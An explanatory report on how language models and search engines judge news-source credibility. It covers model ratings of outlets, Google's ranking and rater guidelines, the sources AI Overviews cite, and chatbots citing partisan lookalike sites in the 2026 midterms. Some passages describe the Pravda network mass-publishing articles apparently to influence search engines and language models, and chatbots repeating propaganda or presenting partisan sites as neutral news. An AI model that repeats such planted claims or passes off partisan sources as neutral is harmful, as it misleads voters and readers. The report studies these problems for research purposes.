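In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) examined how models judge the reliability of news outlets. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets, asked whether each outlet was reliable, and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers rate news sites. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They made more errors on the outlets it rates reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of those unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

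The models rated outlets almost as well from the web address alone as they did with the homepage. Loru and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Without the homepage, Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of what the models needed was therefore already in their training data.

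The models also supplied keywords to explain each verdict. For reliable outlets they gave words about neutrality and transparency, and some often gave "local news". For unreliable outlets they gave "misinformation" and "conspiracy", along with terms from the homepage such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Yet the keywords summarising each homepage were similar for both groups. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models probably rely on word associations and what they already learned about an outlet, rather than assess its reporting. This evidence is indirect, because a model's explanation of its verdict need not match what produced it. A homepage also gives little evidence of whether an outlet corrects its errors, so the models had few better clues.

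Loru and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a fuller procedure. The model chose five criteria from a list of six, fetched the homepage and up to two articles, scored each criterion and gave a verdict. Fifty Italian volunteers without professional expertise followed the same steps. On the 27 Italian outlets that both could assess, Gemini again identified the unreliable outlets but also rated many reliable ones as unreliable. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini and the volunteers both put factual accuracy first. Gemini also gave high priority to whether a site disclosed its owners, while the volunteers rarely considered this and paid more attention to the writing and to emotional language. On this small sample, individual readers did worse than the model by NewsGuard's standard, even after looking at the sites.

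Models may rate outlets better when their prompts are based on the criteria that professional fact-checkers use. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) combined the answers to such prompts and predicted outlets' factuality and political bias considerably better than the methods they used for comparison.

### Which political camp the ratings resemble

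*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compares three open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, with the public as well as experts. The models rated 27 American and 20 German outlets. American public opinion came from a 2025 YouGov poll on how trustworthy people find each outlet. The expert ratings all came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that scores outlets on political lean and factual reporting.

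| Ratings of the 27 American outlets by | Correlation with the three models | Correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |
| All respondents | 0.08 to 0.26 | 0.70 |

The models' ratings were closer to Democrats' than to Independents' or Republicans', but they were much closer to experts'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models' apparent left-wing lean may come from agreeing with experts, whose ratings also resemble Democrats' more than Republicans'. The results for Independents fit this explanation poorly, because Independents agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check slightly more than Democrats did but hardly agreed with the models. The models rated factual reporting for the comparison with experts and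 trustworthiness for the comparison with the public, so their closer agreement with experts may partly reflect the different questions.

The models may also match experts closely partly because they memorized existing ratings, and repeating a memorized rating adds no independent support for it. OpenAI's model named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another site that rates outlets, in 1.8% of its explanations.

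For Germany, Wenzel Neves and colleagues used a survey with seven groups, defined by ideology or by attitude to mainstream media. OpenAI's model came closest to conservative left-wingers, while the other two came closest to people who were critical of mainstream media without rejecting it. The resemblance to the left in the American ratings therefore doesn't seem to hold generally. All three models again agreed much more with the experts, at 0.86 to 0.93.

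### Where models know less

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, had nine models rate the country's 20 most popular outlets and compared the scores with those of 32 people from journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29. The average correlation between the models' scores and the people's was 0.45. This is not far below what Yang and Menczer found, and the difference means little with only 20 outlets. The models again agreed more with one another than with people, with a correlation of 0.72.

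The political labels show the models' lack of knowledge more clearly. By majority vote, the respondents classed 19 of the 20 outlets as independent of the two main parties. Six of the nine models disagreed with the respondents on at least half of the outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the respondents most closely, but it labelled every outlet independent, so it may have known nothing about any of them.

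Prama and Islam also report that the models gave outlets they linked to the Awami League, the left-leaning party that governed until 2024, about 1.5 times the credibility scores of outlets they linked to its main rival. This is weak evidence of party bias. The comparison depends on the models' own labels, which the respondents mostly rejected, and the paper lists GPT-4 both among the models that favour the Awami League and among those that favour its rival. The respondents are also a limited benchmark because they were a small and mostly young group. But the models agreed strongly about outlets whose politics they often seemed to mislabel, which is a reason not to treat agreement among models as a sign of accuracy.

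### Whether lower scores for right-leaning outlets show bias or accuracy

Models might give right-leaning American outlets lower scores because the models underrate them, because those outlets are less accurate on average, or both.

Loru and colleagues found errors that the second explanation doesn't account for. Among outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers sampled 40 outlets for each combination of political lean and NewsGuard verdict, 10,000 times, so the result can't come from a larger number of unreliable right-leaning sites in the data. It depends, however, on NewsGuard's verdicts being right. Loru and colleagues think the models had learned to connect right-wing language with misinformation, because the two often appear together in training text, and then applied the connection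 to legitimate right-leaning journalism.

A rater can be accurate about a group of outlets but unfair to some of its members. Suppose that 10% of left-leaning outlets and 30% of right-leaning outlets are unreliable. A rater who knows only an outlet's politics should give every left-leaning outlet a 90% chance of being reliable and every right-leaning one 70%. Those figures are correct on average, but a careful right-leaning newspaper gets 70% because of what other outlets have published. The rater can correct this by learning more about the individual outlet, which is hardest for less popular ones.

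The example takes for granted that someone knows the true rates of unreliability. In practice the figures come from expert ratings, so the dispute moves to whether those ratings are fair. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of them, covering 11,520 sites in total. The sets used different criteria, such as transparency, accuracy or lack of bias, and still tended to put sites in a similar order. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Four of the sets gave these scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

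| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

All four put the New York Times above Fox News and Fox News above Breitbart. They disagreed about how far apart the outlets were, which a developer would need to know to use the scores as weights. They disagreed most about Common Dreams, a left-wing site, which the fact-checkers placed below Breitbart. The experts did not favor every left-wing outlet. In the composite that Lin and colleagues built from the ratings, the left-wing Daily Kos scored 0.41, below Fox News at 0.53 and the right-wing Daily Caller at 0.47.

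The agreement makes it unlikely that one organisation's peculiar views explain the ranking, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't exclude a bias that all the raters share. The six sets also aren't fully independent. One is a list of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had scored low, and another combines older lists. Among the six, Ad Fontes Media offers the best check on political bias, because a panel with equal numbers from the left, right and centre rates each article.

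In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 sites: 20 mainstream outlets, 22 sites that published highly partisan coverage of real events, and 18 that published fake news. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both parties trusted them more than the other two types. With the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the eight professional fact-checkers in the table. This is strong evidence that the fact-checkers' ranking didn't just reflect a Democratic view of the media.

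This result is less informative about outlets such as CNN and Fox News, because the list had so many fake and highly partisan sites that a group could reach a high correlation just by separating those from well-known newspapers. Wenzel Neves and colleagues used 27 American outlets, nearly all of them household names, and found that Republicans' trust correlated negatively with the expert ratings (−0.47), although the public as a whole still agreed with the experts fairly well (0.70). Pennycook and Rand also found that the group did much worse when they left out ratings from people who didn't know a site. Part of the group's success therefore came from distrust of unfamiliar names, which would also lower its rating of a new and careful outlet.

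Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues argue in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024) that unequal results are not enough to infer bias. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended far more of the conservative users than the liberal ones, but the conservative users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This was true when politically balanced groups of laypeople judged the quality of the sites, and even when only Republicans did. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets that together covered 16 countries. A politically neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore have affected conservatives more.

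By the same reasoning, a lower average score for right-leaning outlets doesn't prove that a model is biased. However, Mosleh and colleagues measured which links people shared, and a few very popular bad sites could account for much of what they found. They did not test whether a typical right-leaning outlet is less accurate than a typical left-leaning one, or whether any model's scores are fair. Their argument also doesn't undermine the result from Loru and colleagues, who compared outlets with the same NewsGuard verdict.

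Critics can reply that experts and models share the same blind spots. Reviewers often give credit for procedures, such as disclosing an outlet's owners, but an established newspaper can follow them all and still get a subject wrong or ignore it. Models learn from text by and about the same newspapers, and perhaps from the ratings themselves, so they could agree with experts because both make the same mistakes. The Republican-only ratings that Mosleh and colleagues used are the best answer, since a purely liberal blind spot could not explain them. But they can't rule out a mistake that people in both parties share, for example because both know established outlets better.

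Nearly all of this evidence consists of opinions about outlets. A more direct test would take a random sample of factual claims from left- and right-leaning outlets, hide which outlet each came from, and have reviewers from both parties check them. Hiding names is practical, since AllSides already does it when it asks Americans to judge an outlet's political lean. In those surveys, Republicans' answers correlated at 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check's labels for lean, though lean may be easier to agree on than trustworthiness. The obstacle is the time and money needed to check claims, which is also why Lin and colleagues defend rating whole sites instead of individual articles.

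## Search ranking and the standards behind it

Google has ranked web pages for the public since 1998. It can't check most of the claims on them, so it estimates a page's quality from other evidence, and it gives most people who type the same query much the same results. That makes Google Search the longest-running large example of institutional trust on the web, although it didn't originally consider what kind of institution had published a page.

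### PageRank

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, based their early ranking on a score called PageRank. A page earns a high score when other pages link to it, especially pages with high scores. A page that links to several others splits its influence equally among them.

score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (sum of score ÷ number of outgoing links, over all the pages that link to this one)

N is the total number of pages. The formula describes an imaginary reader who clicks a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score is the share of time this reader would spend on it.

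Suppose the web consisted of three pages from the crime example. The newspaper links to the police department and the podcaster, the podcaster links to the police department, and the police department links to the newspaper. Each page starts with a score of 1/3, and 0.15/3 is 0.05. The police department receives half of the newspaper's score and all of the podcaster's, so after one round its score is:

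0.05 + 0.85 × (0.333/2 + 0.333) = 0.475

Repeating the calculation for all three pages changes the scores less and less until they settle.

| Page | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police department | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.355 | 0.397 |
| Newspaper | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.454 | 0.388 |
| Podcaster | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.215 |

The newspaper and the podcaster each have one incoming link, but the newspaper ranks far higher because its link comes from the top-ranked page, which links to nothing else. Nobody checked any crime figures to produce this ranking. Even if the podcaster linked to the police page to call its figures invented, the link still raises the police department's score.

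People can also create links just to raise a score. If the podcaster sets up three empty pages that link only to the podcast, the police department's score falls to 0.362. The podcaster's rises to 0.230, even though six pages now share the total. Google has since added many other signals. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary results as ordered mainly by relevance and the authority of the source, and partly by factors such as how recent a page is.

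### The rater guidelines

Google also pays people to judge its results. According to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026), about 16,000 raters work from a 182-page manual that Google first made public in 2015. The manual lists four qualities of a good source, which Google shortens to E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand acquaintance with the subject, such as having used the product under review.
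- Expertise is knowledge or skill.
- Authoritativeness is being a source that people turn to on the subject.
- Trust is being accurate, honest and safe to rely on. Google calls it the "most important member of the E-E-A-T family", as FatRank's *EEAT Quality Rater Guidelines* quotes.

Raters apply a stricter standard to subjects that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life". In 2022, Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* reported that Google had redefined these subjects by how much harm a page could do to individuals or society. For the riskiest ones, the manual put expertise, authoritativeness and trust above every other factor. The subjects include health and personal finance, and until September 2025 they also included topics that could damage "trust in public institutions", according to Briefly's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Updated 9/11*. A page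 accusing a health agency of lying would have had to meet the stricter standard partly because readers might believe it and trust the agency less. Someone who thinks the agency deserves less trust could fairly object that this standard presumes the agency is trustworthy.

Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019), in a section headed "Raters Must Represent the User", instructs raters to represent users in their region and to keep their own political views out of their ratings. Despite its heading, the section does not call for user-relative trust, since it does not instruct raters to imagine a user who distrusts the police or the newspapers.

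Raters' scores help Google decide whether a proposed change to its ranking system is an improvement. Google describes a typical task as a side-by-side test, in which a rater compares the current results for a query with those from the changed system. A rater's score doesn't set any page's position. Human scores have a more direct effect in the post-training of a language model.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reported that Google had expanded the manual with examples of how to rate AI answers. In May 2026 Google's John Mueller repeated that the manual is not a guide to search ranking. Search Engine Roundtable replied that it is still a guide to what Google wants to rank. Both can be right, because Google uses the manual's standard to decide which changes to adopt, and those changes will shape the results over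 time. Outsiders can't see how closely the results follow the manual.

### Audits of partisan skew

In 2018 President Donald Trump accused Google of filling its results for "Trump News" with left-wing media. Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos had collected results from Google's Top Stories box in late 2017. They found that 62% of the articles came from left-leaning outlets, 11% from right-leaning ones, and the rest from outlets with no rating.

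People disagree about why Google shows some news outlets more often than others. In 2019, *The Economist* collected Google News results for every day of 2018 and compared how often each outlet appeared with a prediction based on its audience size and ratings of its accuracy. Left-wing sites did not appear more often than predicted, nor right-wing sites less often, so the newspaper concluded that Google was rewarding reach and reputation. This is good evidence against a deliberate political adjustment, but it will not persuade people who think the accuracy ratings are biased, because the prediction depends on those ratings.

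For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Ronald Robertson and colleagues collected whole result pages from the computers of 187 participants after Trump's inauguration and scored each site by whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. Sites lower on the page leaned further left than those at the top, so Google's ordering moved the average slightly to the right. The lean depended heavily on the query, and the researchers found little evidence that Google tailored results to people's politics. In a later study of the 2018 and 2020 elections, Robertson and another group of colleagues found that the news users clicked on was more partisan and less reliable than the news Google had shown them. The researchers attributed most of the partisanship in what people read to the users' own choices.

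The findings fit a system that applies one standard to everybody, apart from options such as Preferred Sources, which lets users favour outlets they name. Location also makes little difference. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary Google results for the same query in Texas and New Jersey were almost as similar as those from two searches in one place.

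Comparing search engines shows that ranking involves choices. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) audited searches about LGBTIQ+ topics and people, and counted results from sites that NewsGuard scores below its threshold for trustworthiness. Google averaged 0.3 such results on the first page and Bing 0.1. Yandex, a Russian search engine, averaged 1.9, and Mojeek, a small British one, averaged 2.9.

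### How far AI answers follow the ranking

Google now often puts an AI Overview, a summary written by a Gemini model, above its ordinary results. The summary cites its own sources, which often differ from the links below it. Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and found that, on average, only 18% of the pages in either the AI Overview or the ordinary first page of results appeared in both. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the sites in AI Overviews were outside Google's top ten results for the query, and 27% were outside the top hundred.

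The difference looks smaller over many queries. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, found that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68 of their 100 most-cited sites. So AI Overviews seem to use many of the same large sites but cite different pages for a given question. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search shared only about 25 of its top 100 sites with Google. It took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for Google, and almost none from social media.

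Grossman and colleagues also compared Google's ordinary results with Bing's and found even less overlap than between Google's results and its AI Overviews, so a low overlap doesn't mean that the AI answers have worse sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI systems likely choose different sources partly because they split a question into several searches.

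AI answers draw less on popular websites than ordinary search results do. Grossman and colleagues report that the top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most visited websites for 53% of queries, compared with 40% for the first source in AI Overviews and 33% for Gemini. The AI systems were also less likely to cite government and educational sites.

Whether the sources AI Overviews cite are more credible depends on which links they are compared with. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 AI Overviews from trending searches in March and April 2026 and scored the cited sites from 0 to 1 using Lin and colleagues' composite of expert ratings.

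| Ordinary links included | Average score, AI Overview sources | Average score, ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

AI Overviews did much better than the whole page, where half the links went to social media and similar platforms. They did slightly worse than the first three links, which people are most likely to read. This may help explain why other researchers reached less favourable conclusions. According to Xu and colleagues, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found AI Overview sources less credible than ordinary results, though it used broad categories instead of continuous scores. Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing and found the AI engines no better on credibility or political neutrality.

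Good sources also don't guarantee a faithful summary. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages didn't support 11% of them. Some of those unsupported claims may have come from social media pages that the researchers didn't read, which could lower the figure to about 5%. The credibility of a summary's sources had little to do with how faithfully the summary represented them.

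Google's stricter standard should matter most for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The AI Overviews cited only 44% of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on academic and government sources such as Britain's National Health Service. Their sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, which include named authors and dates. The researchers estimated that, in overviews with citations, the cited page supported only 57% of the cited statements. Google also gave answers without sources more often for riskier questions, 17.6% of the time for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones.

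The questions came from a test for chatbots and had a median length of 31 words, so they are harder than most Google searches. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 95% of the health claims in their trending searches. The two figures also come from different checking methods. Still, Agnoli and colleagues compared both kinds of result on the same questions, and the ordinary results came closer to Google's own standard.

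A source can also be missing from a model's answers for reasons unrelated to its reliability. Websites can block Google from using their pages in Gemini's answers. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that had done so, including Reuters, the BBC and *Nature*. The British think tank IPPR argues in *Revealed* (2026) that licensing deals and blocking are shaping which news outlets AI tools use. In IPPR's test, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of responses, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. A user who saw no BBC reporting in ChatGPT might wrongly conclude that the model treats the BBC as unreliable.

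### Official bodies and local news

ChatGPT relies far more on official bodies than on local newspapers when people in Britain ask about their area. Waugh (2026) reported this in October in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, an article for Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Researchers sent five AI assistants 30,000 prompts about 100 towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning and council decisions. ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news for 0.9%. Across the whole test, police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to crime questions.

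The data came from Searchable, which specialises in making businesses visible in AI search and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2% of the time and national ones 18.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.9%, and doesn't explain the difference. Nor does the count show that the answers were wrong, since a council's website is usually the best place to find out what the council decided.

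It is a poor place to find out whether the decision was a mistake, or whether the police changed how they record assaults. A similar case comes from San Diego, California, where the city runs its own news site. Axios' *Google AI search boosts city of San Diego's news narrative* (2026) found that a search for the city's 2026 budget proposal produced an AI Overview that cited the city's site first, above independent news outlets. Institutional trust, as defined earlier, includes journalism as well as government. A system that keeps the government pages and drops the newspaper loses the source most likely to challenge those pages.

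Large countries gain a similar advantage. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that English-language health queries from Singapore, Norway, India and Nigeria mostly led to American or international institutions, even though these countries have their own health authorities. The language of the query affected how often local institutions appeared.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

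A ranking system can only order the pages that exist. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd use the term "data void" for a query that few good pages answer. A new rumour usually creates one, because for the first few hours the people spreading it may be the only ones who have written about it. Even a careful ranking will then put their pages on top.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in 2024. The sites publish millions of articles a year but have few human readers, so researchers suspect that the articles are meant for search engines and language models. Copying a claim across many sites would exploit language models' tendency to favor repeated text, which Schuster and colleagues found.

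Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) then tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of responses and links to the network in 8%, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. The links tended to appear on obscure questions that reliable outlets had not covered, and the paper concluded that these data voids, rather than broader manipulation by the network, explained the results. The two groups asked different questions, and NewsGuard built its prompts around false stories the network had already spread, so it was measuring the network where it was strongest.

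Developers need to detect copies and block the sites if the problem is sheer volume, but a single careful article might do more if the problem is missing coverage. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes work by Morgan Wack and colleagues that gives some support to the missing coverage explanation. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no such fact-checker had. Fact-checkers may choose narratives that are easier to refute, so their articles may not account for the whole gap.

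The wording of a question can affect which sources a model uses. At an event recorded in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the researcher Joseph Bodnar described a test in which chatbots cited Russian propaganda more often the more a question assumed the Russian version of events. ChatGPT was the most susceptible. The language of a question has a similar effect. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that 11 AI tools audited by NewsGuard repeated pro-China false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The paper attributes the difference to the sources available in each language. In both cases, users got sources that matched how they asked, although nobody had decided that the tools should follow users' views about which sources to trust.

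### The NPR and NewsGuard test

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a comparison of chatbots and search engines. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had actually shelled. NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

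| Type of result | Number of results | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |

The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of cases, and all six corrected the question about the monastery. AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links. According to Abu-Fadel, Google's AI Overviews mostly got the questions right, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of them and usually failed.

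NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story, and a search page as a failure only if all its relevant links were false. A search page with one good link and several bad ones therefore passed, although a reader might have clicked a bad one. Because this standard was more lenient for search, the chatbots' lower failure rate is more impressive. But the questions all contained a false premise, and a chatbot that had learned to challenge such questions would do well without necessarily being good at choosing sources for ordinary ones. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the responses NPR counted as failures still gave useful context.

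The test was also hard because some of NPR's questions concerned stories only weeks old. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its own audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and that models start to cite corrections once someone publishes them.

In one of the chatbots' mistakes, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to *Le Point*, a French news magazine that had published no such story. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding.

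## Which sources chatbots cited in the 2026 US midterms

Chatbots depend on retrieval for the latest facts about an election. Three audits recorded which pages chatbots cited before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. In the largest, two researchers found that models relied on familiar sources such as the Associated Press, Wikipedia and state election offices. NewsGuard found partisan lookalike sites, which present themselves as local news but serve a political interest, cited in almost half of the answers it collected from seven chatbots. NPR found them cited in about half of ChatGPT's answers.

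### From the question to the citation

For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days from 17 October to Election Day. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five for each combination of model, race and day. The question was open-ended, so each model had to decide whether a voter needed to know how to cast a ballot, what the candidates stood for or who was ahead.

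For each answer, the researchers traced what the model searched for, which pages it read, and which few it cited. The models already differed in what they searched for.

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it relied on most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Candidates' positions, hardly any polls | Associated Press |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Candidates' positions, hardly any polls | PBS |
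| Grok | Candidates, issues and how to vote | New York Times |

GPT and Claude also cited different kinds of sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site. Each choice has merits. State election offices are the best authority on registration deadlines, and campaign sites are the best authority on what candidates have promised. Campaign sites are a poor authority on whether those promises are any good, but a reader who sees a link to one at least knows who wrote the page.

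Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that averages polls. Kalshi's prices estimate a candidate's chance of winning, not their share of the vote, and a small but steady lead in the polls can mean a very high chance of winning. The market may forecast well, but it has no standing with established journalism, science or government, so institutional trust doesn't obviously explain why these models cited it so often.

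Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. This low overlap probably overstates how different their information was. Yahoo republishes other outlets' articles, so if GPT read a story on the Associated Press's site and Claude read it on Yahoo, they would seem to have used different sources. Two models can also get the same election date from different pages. Still, GPT and Claude both relied heavily on established institutions, but mostly on different ones. A developer who chooses to trust established institutions still has to decide how much weight to give an election office compared with a newspaper.

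Citations don't show whether the answers were right. In May, the company Forum AI published a study in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. The 90% combines three kinds of failure, so it is weak evidence of how often the sources were at fault. Miyazaki and Thompson asked every model the same question in the same way, so their results can't show whether a voter's politics would have changed the sources. They point to MIT's LLM Election Observatory as one of several projects examining how answers shift with a voter's preferences.

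### Sites that pose as local news

Journalists call partisan sites made to look like local news outlets "pink slime", after a cheap filler in ground beef. Both progressive and conservative funders have paid for them, according to the Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news*. Most of the sites the centre studied belonged to Metric Media, a network of more than 1,100 sites with ties to conservative and pro-business groups. The majority had no locally reported content.

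Democrats' allies have used the same method. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) reported that before the 2022 midterms, at least 51 sites with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald mixed local sports items with articles that favoured Democratic candidates. Political groups could then use the favourable articles in their campaign messages.

The owners are often hard to identify. The California Courier, a conservative-leaning site, doesn't disclose its ownership, although its Facebook page includes the line "Our mission is transparency", according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026). In Alaska, a local news outlet called the Juneau Independent investigated who was behind two new publications about the state's Senate race. It traced The Alaska Independent to a publisher called American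 Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The Juneau Independent also clarified that it is not connected to The Alaska Independent.

### NewsGuard's test of seven chatbots

NewsGuard's analysts published their audit in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September. They collected 168 chatbot answers to election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning lookalike sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the percentage of each chatbot's answers that cited at least one such site. The counts below are calculated from those percentages, assuming NewsGuard collected 24 answers from each chatbot.

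| Chatbot | Answers citing a lookalike site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably too large to be chance, but only four answers separate Copilot from Meta AI.

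In 7.7% of all answers, a lookalike site was the only source the chatbot named in the text, though other links may have followed. Only one answer out of 168 mentioned that a cited site was partisan. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the analysts as writing that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may not reflect the leaning towards left-wing outlets that Khan and colleagues measured in their experiment. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period, so a search system with no political leaning might have produced a similar gap. The two shares add up to 48.2%, which suggests that no answer cited lookalikes from both sides.

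NewsGuard makes money from this problem by charging $4.95 a month for a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Pew Research Center reports that NewsGuard is also launching a news chatbot limited to sources it rates as reliable. Since anyone can count links, bias is more likely to come from the choice of prompts. NewsGuard chose prompts involving particular lookalike sites, so the 48.2% figure is not an estimate of how often such sites appear when people ask ordinary questions about an election.

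Miyazaki and Thompson found that GPT cited election offices and the Associated Press, while Claude cited mostly news. But in NewsGuard's test, half of Claude's answers and more than two-thirds of ChatGPT's cited a site that only looked like a news outlet. These results are compatible because a model can generally favour news organisations and still mistake another site for one, which makes it more likely to cite that site.

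### The Kalamazoo Beacon

An NPR reporter asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

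The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified them as part of a group of 37 sites. Registration records show that all 37 were set up on 15 September, all but one within eight minutes. The articles then appeared in batches, which led VisionHeight to suspect that the operator had used AI to write some of them. NPR couldn't identify the operator. The House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement, and McCann didn't respond.

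NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions on 22 and 23 October, and 19 of the answers cited sites in the network. Seventeen of those answers cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and the other two cited statewide sites, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). NPR asked each question only once, and a chatbot's sources can change between attempts. NPR was also looking for this network, so its figure, like NewsGuard's, describes the races where such sites were active.

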